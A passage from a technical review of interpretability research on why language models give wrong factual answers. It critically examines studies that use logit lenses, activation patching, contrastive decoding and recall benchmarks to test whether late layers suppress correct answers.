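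Two results suggest that the content of the answer also matters. Simple copying does not obviously explain why κ is higher on deep-constraint questions in the three largest models. And probes that Marín trained and tested within a single domain separate correct from incorrect runs almost perfectly from the early middle layers onwards.

The probes may be detecting particular words rather than correctness. The deep-constraint transport questions are about things that must be at the destination or are too heavy to carry on foot, so "drive" is presumably the right answer to most of them, and a probe that detected only that word would do well. Even a probe that did detect correctness wouldn't show that the network uses the information.

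### Whether there was an answer to turn away from

In support of the third step, Marín argues in the article that a model that had never learned that Paris is the capital of France would show a flat or noisy κ, because it would have nothing to suppress. The results for random words are evidence against this, because the score for "Promotion" rises when the word appears in the prompt, even though no stored fact links it to the colour of mangoes. An appended wrong answer can lower κ in the same way, whether or not the model has stored the right one.

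Marín's results on neutral questions suggest the same thing. In the first version, the cosine between the hidden states of the two runs fell to 0.59 on neutral questions and 0.49 on deep-constraint questions, or angles of about 54 and 61 degrees. Most of the divergence therefore appears even when the question involves no specialist rule. A breakdown of κ by category would be more useful, but Marín plots κ in incorrect runs as one average over all three categories. The revision describes a release of the raw readings for every question, which would let others plot each category separately.

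The starting point is too weak a basis for the fourth step, because a κ of about 0.5 shows no preference for either token. In the article, Marín writes that the correct token gains probability in the early layers and then loses it, but in the revision he describes only a fall. Even an early gain would not show what the model was going to answer, because the wrong token is already in place by then.

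Marín argues in the article that facts compete with context, and that the direction a sentence has already taken can outweigh a fact that was rare in the training text. In the incorrect runs, the most obvious context favouring "aspirin" is the "aspirin" he appended, so his preferred explanation is not far from conformity.

### The patching result and the size threshold

To find which layers cause the low κ, Marín patched one layer at a time, replacing the hidden state entering it in the incorrect run with the one from the correct run. He then measured how much of the correct token's score came back:

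e(l) = (patched − incorrect) / (correct − incorrect)

Each term is the correct token's score in the run named. A value of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none.

In LLaMA-2 13B, the average was between −0.05 and 0.01 in the early, middle and late layers. In Mistral 7B it was between 0.16 and 0.23, and 0.32 on deep-constraint questions, but the standard deviations were close to 1. Marín treats this as a null result and leaves open whether many layers each contribute a little or the patch missed a local mechanism.

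StableLM-2 1.6B gave values of about 1 at every depth and 1.38 on control questions. Marín excludes this model because the software paired the wrong layers, so the patch inserted nearly finished states everywhere.

The null result is strange. If the two runs differ only in the last token, the hidden states for the question are identical in both. Copying the last position's state from the correct run into the incorrect run then makes the two runs identical from that layer on, so recovery should be exactly 1 at every layer, wherever the network processes the fact. Marín argues that a patch at the first layer can't supply the later computation, but the later layers still run after the patch and would do that computation on the new state.

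An average near zero therefore suggests that the inputs or the patch differed from the description. The runs may have contained whole sentences, like the example answers in the appendix, and the patch may have changed only one of the many positions where the runs differed. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the null result is weak evidence about whether or where suppression happens.

The size threshold that Marín withdrew was set at 1.6 billion weights because the pattern appeared in StableLM-2 1.6B but not in Qwen2 1.5B. These two models are almost the same size and come from different families, so the comparison was weak evidence for a threshold even before the tokenizer problem was found. Llama 3.2 1B is also evidence against the threshold, since it is smaller than both models and its κ still falls.

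### Two controls that would help

Marín names two missing controls in the revision. The first is a run with a random token, an unrelated word about as common as the real answers. If "promotion" follows the warfarin question and the lens favours it over "acetaminophen" about as strongly as it favoured "aspirin", the low κ reflects a general tendency to accommodate whatever comes next. If "aspirin" has a much larger effect, its meaning matters. That still wouldn't establish suppression, because a plausible wrong answer may be easier to accommodate than a random word.

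Turning off the attention heads behind entrainment would test conformity more directly. Niu and colleagues traced the effect to 3% to 10% of heads, and setting their output to zero brought the models' answers close to their answers without the context. Liu and Chu found a smaller set of 2% to 4% of heads that they could turn off without hurting performance. If κ in incorrect runs recovered with these heads off, conformity would be the better explanation.

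The second missing control is a logit lens reading of the question alone. Garcia recommends a behavioural version of this as a minimum for experiments that corrupt a model's written reasoning, because a model that can answer from the question alone may not be using the reasoning. Marín has already run each question without an answer to get his baseline, so he would only need to apply the logit lens to the last position of that run.

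If κ rises and stays high, the model favours the correct answer until someone appends the wrong one, and the incorrect run shows the model following its input. If κ never rises, the lens detects no correct answer for the model to turn away from, although the answer could be present in a form that the lens can't decode. A κ that rises in the middle layers and falls in the later ones would support the article's claim if the model then got the question wrong on its own.

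## Following the correct answer through the layers when a model errs

Marín measured κ in runs where he had already supplied the answer. A more direct test is to let the model make its own mistake and read the hidden state at the last position of the question, layer by layer. If late suppression caused the mistake, the correct token should rank first partway through the network and then drop in rank.

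### One fact asked in two ways

Jiang and colleagues ran this test in 2024 on Llama-2-7B-chat, a version of Llama 2 trained for conversation. They took 24 kinds of fact, such as a person's native language or the city where a company has its headquarters, and wrote several prompts for each, more than 30,000 in total. They then compared the correct and incorrect runs for facts that the model got right with one prompt and wrong with another.

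One of these facts is that Isaac Barrow worked in mathematics. The model completes "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but completes "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" with "not clear from the provided biographical information".

In the second run, the probability of "mathematics" stays low at every layer under both the logit lens and the tuned lens. Judging by these lenses, this wording never led the model to recall the answer, so later layers had nothing to suppress. Another published example, however, looks like late suppression. At the depth where recall normally happens, the correct token becomes about as probable in the failed run as in the successful one, but its probability then falls in later layers.

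The tuned lens also shows the wrong output for the Barrow question from the first layer, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as a guess that the model holds throughout. But the output begins with "not", one of the most common words in English, and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that common tokens dominate the tuned lens's top predictions in early layers. The top ranking of "not" in the early layers may therefore have little to do with Barrow.

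His case isn't a hallucination in the sense used here either, because the model declines to answer. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 200 errors by hand and found that only a little over half named a wrong entity. The rest were expressions of uncertainty or irrelevant text, so the averages Jiang and colleagues report mix false answers with non-answers.

### What the 31% figure counts

To see which pattern is more common, Jiang and colleagues counted how often the correct token ranked first in the whole vocabulary under the logit lens. The average peak frequency was 31% in failed runs and 78% in successful ones. The figures for ranking in the top five were 57% and 93%. They conclude that in most failures the model doesn't extract the fact in its intermediate layers at all.

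The 31% is an average of peak rates across different kinds of fact, not the share of errors that late suppression causes. For each kind of fact, the researchers looked among the layers before the output for the one where the correct token most often ranked first, and recorded how often it did so there.

The peak rate at a single layer leaves out prompts where the correct token ranks first only at other layers. Suppose the correct token ranks first at layer 24 in 31 of 100 failed prompts about native languages, and at layer 21 in 20 of the 100. If no prompt is in both groups, the correct token ranked first at one of these layers in 51 prompts, but the peak rate is still 31%.

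Averaging over kinds of fact can make the figure too high or too low. If one kind has 900 failures and a peak of 10%, and another has 100 failures and a peak of 52%, the average is 31%, but the correct token ranked first at those peak layers in 142 of the 1,000 failures, or 14%.

Even a correct count of first places could include cases where the model didn't suppress an answer, since a default guess such as "English" can rank first, and a token can lose first place just because a rival rises. The lens also misses some correct answers. The model outputs the correct token in every successful run, but the lens ranks that token first at the peak layer in only 78% of them. It presumably misses some correct answers in the failed runs too.

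The percentage also depends on which questions were selected. Every failure in the sample concerns a fact that the model stated correctly for another prompt. The sample excludes errors about facts the model never learned, which would probably lower the percentage.

Jiang and colleagues provide better evidence of suppression by measuring what each attention block and MLP adds to the correct token's score. In failed runs, some support for the correct answer appears around layer 20, and MLPs near the end of the network then reduce it while raising the wrong answer's score. Jiang and colleagues also set individual blocks to zero, but they report the results as changes in token probabilities, so we can't tell how many wrong answers became right.

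A late MLP can reduce a model's confidence in the correct answer even when the model gets it right. In *Darkness Visible* (2026), a study of a 12-layer model, the last MLP slightly reduces confidence in the correct continuation "Lincoln" after "Abraham", although the lens ranks "Lincoln" first from the earliest layer. To implicate late MLPs in errors, a study would at least need to show that they reduce confidence in correct answers more in failed runs than in successful ones.

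### Answers that get lost on the way from the subject

To answer a question about Barrow, the model first builds up information about him at the position of his name, and attention then carries the relevant part to the last position. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) asked which of these steps fails when a model hallucinates. They tested a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights and two slightly smaller models, Pythia and GPT-J, on about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank queries, such as "The capital city of France is".

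One study applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject. If the correct answer didn't reach the top 1% of the vocabulary at any layer, the study classed the error as an enrichment failure, meaning that the model hadn't gathered enough information about the subject. It classed the other errors as extraction failures, meaning that the information was there but attention didn't pick out the right piece. By this rule, extraction failures make up 78% of errors in Llama 2, 70% in Pythia and 33% in GPT-J.

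The 78% is weaker evidence than it looks that models lose answers they have found, because the threshold is very generous. In Llama 2, a token passes if it ranks 320th or better at just one of 32 layers. If a token's rank at each layer were random and independent of the others, more than a quarter of all tokens would pass. Real layers aren't independent, but a plausible answer has a better chance of passing than a random token. For example, many cities might rank highly when the model processes the name of a French politician.

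The readings also come from the wrong position to test for late suppression. Information about the answer can be present at the subject's position but never reach the last position, which is a recall failure. For extraction failures, Yu and colleagues find that upper-layer attention fails to separate the correct answer from other information associated with the subject. This differs from late suppression, in which an MLP subtracts an answer that has already reached the last position.

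To check the two causes, they added random noise to the subject's vectors until the model ranked the correct answer above the wrong one, then copied single states from that run into the original one. The states that made the most difference came from lower MLPs for enrichment failures and from upper attention blocks for extraction failures. This supports treating enrichment and extraction as separate steps, although a run in which noise happens to produce the right answer is a questionable substitute for successful recall.

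### Newer counts of readable answers

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, address default guesses more carefully. They asked each of eight models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, 500 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about famous and obscure subjects. For every failure, they compared the first token of the correct answer with up to eight decoys, the first tokens of other answers to the same kind of question. They call the correct answer readable if its best reading between 40% and 90% of the way through the network beats every decoy's best reading.

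The correct answer is readable in 23% to 42% of failures with the logit lens, depending on the model, in 33% to 43% with the tuned lens, and in 27% to 31% with a trained probe. By chance, the correct token would beat eight decoys one time in nine, or 11%. A control probe trained on randomly chosen answers scores close to that, at 10% to 15%. So in some of the failures, the model's layers contain information about the correct answer.

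The three methods often disagree about which failures have a readable correct answer, and all three find one in only 10% to 16% of cases. "Readable" is also a weaker condition than the one Jiang and colleagues used, which counted answers that ranked first among all tokens. "Oasis" could count as readable by beating eight other bands, even if dozens of unrelated tokens ranked above it.

If these answers had been close to the output before something suppressed them, they should be easier to bring back. Ruscio and Thompson tested this by editing the final hidden state to point towards the correct token as strongly as it typically does in successful runs. The edit made the model pick the correct first token in 83% to 92% of all failures. When they matched readable and unreadable failures by how far the correct token trailed at the end, the readable ones recovered less often in all eight models,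 though the difference was clear in only five. The full answer was right in just 30% to 38% of the edited failures.

They also searched for questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another, and found 18 to 45 usable pairs per model. They copied the hidden state that enters the last quarter of the network from the successful run into the failed one, then let the remaining layers run as usual. This produced the correct first token in 56% to 89% of cases, while copying a state from a different question did so in at most 12%.

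Any patch from a successful wording copies the answer along with the state, so this one doesn't test whether a suppressed answer can be restored. It does show that the last quarter of the network usually preserves the correct answer when the state it receives supports that answer strongly enough. Most of these failures therefore seem to start earlier. The late layers still contribute something, because replacing only the outputs of the late MLPs with those from the successful run recovered 50% to 90%.

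An earlier version of this paper contained an error that is easy to make when looking for late drops. Common software returns the final hidden state already rescaled for the output layer, whereas the states from earlier layers still need rescaling. Ruscio and Thompson had rescaled the final state again. The top token they read from it then matched the model's real output in only 16% to 88% of cases, compared with 96% to 100% after the correction. This mistake could make an answer seem to disappear at the last step.

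### Errors in which the correct answer never leads

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to which a model assigns a probability of at least 95%. In Mistral-7B, the correct token ranks first in only about 4% of these cases and below 50th in more than a third. They describe this as suppression, but a low rank doesn't show that the correct token ever ranked high.

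Other results from Huang and colleagues suggest that the correct answer usually wasn't ahead before the model erred. For the first 85% of the layers, the logit lens gives the two leading tokens almost equal scores, so neither is clearly ahead. The wrong answer then takes the lead within about three layers. Huang and colleagues also trained linear probes on the intermediate states and found no sign of a hidden correct token.

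Confident correct answers follow the same path, with almost no lead until the last 15% of the network. This makes the missing lead less informative, since the logit lens evidently doesn't detect even successful recall until late. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, avoids the output layer. He asked four models 2,256 factual questions with recurring answers, such as "Argentina", and averaged the hidden states for questions that a model answered the same way. Each average is the centre of that answer's region, so he could check which centre a new question's hidden state was nearest to.

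In Llama-3.1-8B, the nearest centre matches the model's eventual answer for 32% of questions at layer 14 and for 71% at layer 15. A similar jump occurs in the other three models, at a depth of between 62% and 71% of the network. The centres come from the answers the models give, right or wrong, so wrong answers follow the same procedure as correct ones.

Rana then looked at near misses, questions that a model answers wrongly when they are open-ended but correctly when they are multiple choice. At the layer of the jump, the correct answer's centre is already close, with a median rank of 1 or 2 depending on the model, compared with 4 to 8 for other errors. Rana calls the correct answer in a near miss a runner-up, but a median rank of 1 means that its centre was the nearest in at least half of that model's near misses. In some of these, the correct answer may have led briefly before another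 overtook it. But the regions are still forming at that layer, and the nearest centre predicts the model's own answer for only 67% to 83% of all questions.

He also shifted the hidden states of wrongly answered questions from the centre for the model's answer to the centre for the correct answer. At 90% depth, this corrected 83% to 97% of the errors, while random shifts of the same size corrected 2% to 4%. Shifts towards a randomly chosen third answer worked about as well as shifts towards the correct one, so the last layers don't seem to treat true answers differently from false ones. Shifts soon after the jump worked less often, possibly because later layers add the original wrong answer back. They could do this even if the model had never represented the correct answer.

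*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested much larger models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions that require recalling two numbers and adding them. When the models fail, the sum is almost entirely absent from the residual stream. It appears among the top two number tokens 10 to 16 times more often when they succeed. The two recalled numbers are easier to read when the models fail, as in DeepSeek V3, where the lens finds them in 55% of failed runs and 34% of successful ones. In failed runs, the model appears to have recalled the numbers but not added them.

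*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) reports a similar result for a number comparison that one model gets right in a plain format but wrong in a question-and-answer format. At layer 25 of 32, the probability of the correct answer's first token jumps to 22% in the plain format. In the question-and-answer format it is 0.3%, and the most likely token is "both".

### Late layers that lower the correct answer

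The clearest claim of late suppression in text models comes from work on letter counting. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families how many times a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, so guessing would score 33%, and the models did little better.

The models nevertheless encoded the correct count. Probes recovered it from the hidden state at the last token of the word with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. Accuracy was lower at the last position of the prompt in Qwen2.5-3B, the one model for which the paper compares positions, so some of the information had already been lost by then.

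Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to track the gap in probability between the model's answer and the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap widens by about 4 percentage points at the second-to-last MLP, 9 at the final attention block and 8 at the final MLP. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the late widening comes from the final MLP, which adds about 7.5 points. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions show a similar pattern.

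The models' answers suggest a simpler reading, in which a fixed preference for one answer produces the measured widening and no layer responds to the correct count. Qwen2.5-3B answers "1" to almost everything. If its last layers always raise "1", whatever the word, they would appear to suppress "2" when the correct count is 2. They would also raise the correct answer when the count is 1, but the analysis includes only wrong answers, so it leaves those runs out.

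The model still fails to use information that the probes can find. But a probe on the word's last token doesn't show that "2" was ever the leading candidate at the position where the model answers. Datta and colleagues also haven't tested whether disabling the late components produces correct counts. If those components only make "1" more likely, removing them might leave the model's answers no better than chance.

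Models that describe images provide examples closer to the full pattern. *Towards Understanding How Knowledge Evolves in Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines LLaVA-1.5, which passes an image through a visual encoder and then into a 32-layer language model. Here, "hallucination" means a description that doesn't match the picture.

Around layer 20, the words that fit the image rise sharply in probability. In several of the published errors, the probabilities change sharply again nearer the output. "Sheep" leads and then falls while "dog" rises, and "red" replaces "black". Wang and colleagues suggest that expectations from the language model's training, such as that apples are red, enter in the late layers and override the information from the image.

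They also tested the effect of skipping layers, since a claim of suppression needs evidence from an intervention. Skipping only the layers where the change occurs kept most of the description intact and corrected some errors, such as changing "toothbrush" to "food". Skipping everything from about layer 20 to the last few layers produced more errors. These are selected examples, though, and the paper doesn't give the fraction of errors that show the pattern or that disappear when the layers are skipped. Wang and colleagues also say that nobody has observed these changes in language models with text-only input. Their mechanism depends on a conflict between the image and the language model's expectations, which a plain factual question doesn't have.

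### Late layers that rescue the correct answer

Late layers can also reverse a wrong answer. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) introduces 278 pairs of short contexts. The contexts in each pair differ only in a detail that flips the answer, such as a negation. A made-up example is "the door is locked" and "the door is not locked", with "open" and "shut" as the possible continuations.

At each layer, Deng subtracted the second answer's logit lens score from the first's in both contexts, then subtracted the second context's difference from the first's. This removes any general preference for one of the words. Suppose the first context raises the difference by 2 points, the second lowers it by 2, and the first word scores 1 point higher regardless of context. The differences are then 3 and −1, and subtracting gives 4, which depends only on the contexts.

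The models got at least 97% of the pairs right. But between 25% and 90% of the way through the network, the measurement often pointed towards the wrong answer before the last layers corrected it. Deng calls the point where it pointed most strongly towards the wrong answer the wrong-dip.

A lens can create such a dip by decoding the middle layers inaccurately, so Deng also ran a transplant test. He copied a middle-layer hidden state into a neutral prompt and let the model continue. In the Qwen2.5 models, the transplanted state pushed the model towards the wrong word. This suggests that the wrong preference was in the state itself. It may also suggest that the late correction depends on attention to the original sentence, which is missing from the neutral prompt.

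In Llama-3-8B, the raw logit lens gave a dip of 0.72, while the transplant test gave 0.023, about a thirtieth of that. Tuned lenses didn't resolve the disagreement, because one trained on text like the test pairs shrank the dip and one trained on general text brought it back. Deng concludes that comparisons between model families need the transplant test. That test can miss information that a state carries but that has no effect in an unfamiliar prompt. Even so, a lens curve from a Llama model is clearly poor evidence of how strongly the model preferred an answer halfway through its layers. Several of the studies of factual errors, including Jiang and colleagues', rely on such curves.

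To test whether the last layers restore the correct answer, Deng scaled down what the final 15% of the layers add to the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing their contribution entirely lowered accuracy on the negation pairs only from 98% to 95%. The answers that changed were mostly those with large dips. In the third of pairs with the largest dips, 11% flipped, while none did in the third with the smallest. In a second set of 200 pairs, which ask who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%. In Llama-3-8B, they were 6.7% and 0%. So even in Llama, where the raw dip overstates the effect, late layers matter more for some answers than for others.

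Deng's pairs test how a model reads a sentence in its prompt, not whether it can recall a fact. But they show late layers correcting early guesses, so when a model errs, a correct answer that ranked first in the middle layers may also have been provisional.

### Decoding from earlier layers

If late suppression were a common cause of factual errors, a model should become more accurate when it takes its answer from an earlier layer. A popular method called DoLa, for "decoding by contrasting layers", seems at first to test this. It does use an earlier layer, but it subtracts that layer's prediction from the final one. For a token t, the score is

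log q_final(t) − log q_early(t)

where q_final and q_early are the probabilities that the output layer gives to the token at the final layer and at an earlier one. The method picks the early layer whose prediction differs most from the final one, and discards tokens that the model considers very unlikely.

DoLa therefore gives higher scores to tokens whose probability rises in the late layers. If "Oasis" goes from 0.05 at the early layer to 0.3 at the final layer, while "Blur" goes from 0.4 to 0.5, ordinary decoding would choose "Blur". The DoLa scores are 1.79 for "Oasis" and 0.22 for "Blur", so DoLa corrects the error. If late layers instead suppress "Oasis" from 0.6 to 0.3 while "Blur" rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the scores are −0.69 and 0.92, and DoLa favours "Blur" even more strongly than ordinary decoding does. DoLa would help with suppression only if the early layer it used came before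 "Oasis" had risen.

DoLa assumes that factual knowledge enters in the later layers and sometimes doesn't raise the correct answer enough. A large improvement from DoLa would therefore be evidence against late suppression as the usual cause of errors, but the improvement is small in most models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) retested DoLa in *Steering off Course* on ten models with two multiple-choice benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and FACTOR, which asks for the factual continuation of a news passage. The table gives accuracy with the best settings they found.

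| Model | TruthfulQA, ordinary | TruthfulQA, DoLa | FACTOR, ordinary | FACTOR, DoLa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1 7B | 26% | 32% | 58% | 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% | 26% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% | 29% | 72% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 32% | 76% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% | 32% | 76% | 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 25% | 25% | 67% | 67% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% | 37% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37% | 34% | 83% | 82% |
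| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 35% | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% | 39% | 82% | 82% |

Only Llama 1, the family on which DoLa was first tested, improves by more than a point on both benchmarks. Da Silva and colleagues offer an explanation that is also relevant to suppression. On TruthfulQA, the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers both stay low and then start to rise at the same layer. An earlier layer's prediction therefore gives little information about which answer is right, whether one subtracts it or trusts it.

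DoLa does no better on confident errors. When Huang and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with settings that kept at least 97% of the correct answers, confident errors fell from 324 to 297 (8.3%).

Newer versions change what the method subtracts. *PruneCD* (2025) contrasts the model with a copy that has some layers removed, and reports more factual output than DoLa. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attention patterns to choose the early layer and matches or beats DoLa on the same two benchmarks, but hasn't tested free-form answers. Like DoLa, both methods penalise what a weaker or unfinished version of the model predicts, so their gains don't show that earlier layers had the right answer.

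Turning down the late layers comes closer to the right test. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, tried this on a Qwen2.5-7B model that operates websites and sometimes tries to click on buttons that don't exist. These errors are about the page the model is given, not stored facts, but earlier work had attributed similar errors to late MLPs overpowering attention. Their best configuration halved the MLP outputs in layers 22 to 24 of 28 and tripled the attention outputs in layer 22. This fixed 8.9% of invented actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. About a third of the model's 2,071 actions were invented, so at those rates the change would fix about 60 actions and break about 34.

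## Behavioural tests of whether the missing fact was stored

Jiang and colleagues looked only at errors about facts that the model had stated correctly for another prompt, so their counts don't measure how many of a model's errors concern facts it has stored. An experimenter can find that out by asking about the same fact in other ways and checking whether the model ever answers correctly. This doesn't require access to hidden states, so it also works for commercial models whose weights outsiders can't inspect.

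### Five profiles for a fact

Calderon and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion in Israel did this on a large scale in February 2026. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. They tested 13 models with and without thinking, which means letting the model write intermediate text before its answer. Each model answered every question eight times in each setting, and another model graded the roughly 4.5 million answers.

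Each fact links two things in the order the Wikipedia text mentions them, such as Oasis and then the Boardwalk. Two of the ten questions test storage. Both show the model the source passage up to the point where "the Boardwalk" would appear. One asks the model to continue the sentence, and the other replaces the last sentence with a question. Four more test knowledge without the passage. Two ask in different words where Oasis played its first gig, and two ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions of these.

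The grade for a question is

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

which leaves out refusals and partly right answers. The model passes if g is above 0.5. It encodes the fact if it passes at least one of the two storage tests without thinking, and it knows the fact if it passes all four knowledge questions. Facts that it doesn't know even with thinking count as encoding failures or recall failures, depending on whether it encodes them. The other three profiles are:

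- **Recall with thinking:** the model encodes the fact and knows it only with thinking.
- **Direct recall:** it encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
- **Inference without encoding:** it fails both storage tests but knows the fact with thinking, perhaps by working it out from other facts.

The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for eight of the 13 models.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
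| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 7.4 | 23.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

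GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models encode 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, Gemini-3-Pro encodes but fails to recall 26% of all the facts, and GPT-5 34%. (The paper's introduction gives a range of 25% to 33%, but the full breakdown supports the slightly higher figures.) With thinking, the share encoded but not recalled falls to 11% to 12%. GPT-5.2 does a little worse than GPT-5 on both counts. The newest of these models date from late 2025, so the figures don't describe the models that OpenAI and Google offer now.

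By contrast, the small Gemma 3 1B fails to encode 85% of the facts, and most of its errors apparently involve facts it never stored. Larger Gemma models store many more facts, but recall failures also rise, from 13% of facts in the 1B model to about a third in the 12B and 27B models.

The high storage rates also depend on the choice of facts. Calderon and colleagues took facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages because models were likely to have stored them, and dropped any fact whose questions had more than one possible answer. A model that encodes 98% of these may well encode a far smaller share of facts that appeared once in a local newspaper.

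### One success against one failure

The two definitions treat mixed results in opposite ways. One pass out of two is enough for a fact to count as stored, while one fail out of four is enough for it to count as unknown.

Suppose a model completes the Oasis passage correctly five times out of eight and gets the other storage test wrong all eight times. It then answers three of the four knowledge questions correctly every time, and the fourth four times out of eight. The model counts as encoding the fact because it passes one storage test, but not as knowing it, because its g on the fourth question is exactly 0.5, which is a fail. If thinking doesn't help, the fact counts as a recall failure, even though the model got 28 of 32 ordinary answers right and only 5 of 16 when given the passage, which was supposed to help it recall the fact.

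The same thing can happen across a whole benchmark. Suppose a model passes each of the two storage tests for 80% of facts and each of the four knowledge questions for 90%, with all results independent. It would be counted as encoding 96% of the facts (1 − 0.2²), because passing either storage test is enough, but as knowing only 66% (0.9⁴), because it must pass all four questions. It would appear to have a serious recall problem even though it does better on every knowledge question than on either storage test.

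Real results aren't independent, since a model that gets one wording right will usually get the other right too. Even so, requiring several correct answers has a large effect on the published figures for GPT-5. GPT-5 answers both questions in the original direction correctly for 82.9% of the facts it encodes and fails at least one for the other 17%. Requiring the two reversed questions as well raises the failures to 35%. About half of GPT-5's recall gap therefore comes from facts it can recall in the direction in which Wikipedia states them.

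Calderon and colleagues justify the asymmetry by arguing that one success in a familiar setting is evidence that the fact is somewhere in the weights, however often the model fails elsewhere, whereas we wouldn't normally say someone knows a fact if they got it wrong whenever the question changed. That seems a fair definition of robust knowledge, but it means that the profiles describe facts rather than individual answers. When Calderon and colleagues attribute more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors to recall failure, they are counting facts about which the model got at least one question wrong, and it may have answered other questions about the same fact correctly.

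The paper also repeats the analysis with five other pass marks, up to 0.99. Storage stayed close to saturation in the strongest models, and recall failures made up an even larger share of errors, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of 0.5. The one-of-two and four-of-four rules stayed the same throughout, so the analysis doesn't show whether the result depends on them.

### What the passage might give away

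The storage tests become less reliable as the passages give more clues to the missing fact. One passage, about the Scottish band Love and Money, gives the year and city in which the band formed, names three founders who came from another band, Friends Again, and breaks off after "along with bassist". The missing name is Bobby Paterson, and these details could help a model guess it even if the model only loosely associates Paterson with Glasgow bands of the 1980s.

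To prevent this, the designers had Gemini-2.5-Pro reject answers that a reader could predict from the passage alone, such as the country of an airline based in Johannesburg. Some guessable answers seem to have got through. One question is which institution borrowed the fossil "Apex" in December 2024. The answer, the American Museum of Natural History, would be a sensible guess for a model that had never read about the loan.

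When a model makes a lucky guess on a storage test, a fact it never stored is misclassified, usually as a recall failure instead of an encoding failure. A good control would use passages about events after the model's training ended. If the model completed 10% of those correctly, we would know roughly how much of its apparent storage to discount.

The small models provide a partial check. Gemma 3 1B passes a storage test for only 14% of the facts, so fluency alone isn't enough to work out most of the answers from the passages. Larger models are presumably better at guessing, but guessing seems unlikely to explain most of the difference between 14% and 98%.

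Faulty questions are another possible source of false recall failures. The researchers removed 43 facts by hand after four strong models had all failed the same question. They then checked 50 facts where three of the four had failed and found 3 more errors. That is too few to change the overall results, but faulty questions will tend to make up a larger share of the best models' failures, because those models fail less often.

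### Rare facts and reversed questions

To see which facts are hard to recall, Calderon and colleagues compared popular facts, from the most visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages, with rare facts, from the least visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encodes 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it encodes, it directly recalls 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. The gap in recall is about four times the gap in encoding. Small models such as Gemma 3 4B are also much less likely to encode rare facts than popular ones.

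Nearly every model does worse on reversed questions. GPT-5's pass rate falls from 82.9% to 74% when the question is reversed, for example by naming the Boardwalk and asking for Oasis. Earlier researchers called this the reversal curse and often took it to mean that the model had learned the link in only one direction.

Calderon and colleagues think the model holds the link in both directions, because the difficulty disappears in multiple choice. Nine of the 13 models even do better on reversed multiple-choice questions than on direct ones. I don't find this decisive, and the reason is simple

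A multiple-choice question lists "Oasis" as an option, so the model can check each option using the link it learned in the original direction, from Oasis to the Boardwalk. A model that had stored nothing in the other direction could still pass.

The bigger models fail only on the reversed questions for 40% to 50% of the facts that count as unknown. If the reverse link is missing from the weights, these errors are closer to encoding failures. The storage tests can't show whether it is missing, because they run only in the original direction, and a reversed passage would usually contain the answer.

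Calderon and colleagues ran 104 comparisons between questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's phrasing and more conversational ones, and found no significant differences after correction. However, these tests compare overall success rates, so they can't detect changes on individual facts that cancel out. If a change in wording made a model get 5% of the facts wrong that it had previously got right, and a different 5% right that it had previously got wrong, its success rate would stay the same.

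### Why thinking helps with a one-step fact

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovers 40% to 65% of the facts that a model encodes but doesn't directly know, even though questions such as where Oasis first played don't require a chain of reasoning. For GPT-5, the share is 64%, or 21.5 of the 33.7 percentage points in the table. Thinking recovers less than 20% of the facts that the models don't encode.

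Thinking improves recall most where direct recall is weakest. It adds 20.1 points to Gemini-3-Pro's recall of rare facts and 11.3 to its recall of popular ones. For GPT-5, it cuts the gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

When models trained to think do so, they also answer more questions correctly almost every time. That wouldn't happen if thinking only made their answers more varied, though extra variety could lead a model that was wrong eight times out of eight to be right twice. Extra variety may explain the results for the Gemma models, which think only because the prompt tells them to. With thinking, they get at least one right answer to more questions but answer fewer questions reliably.

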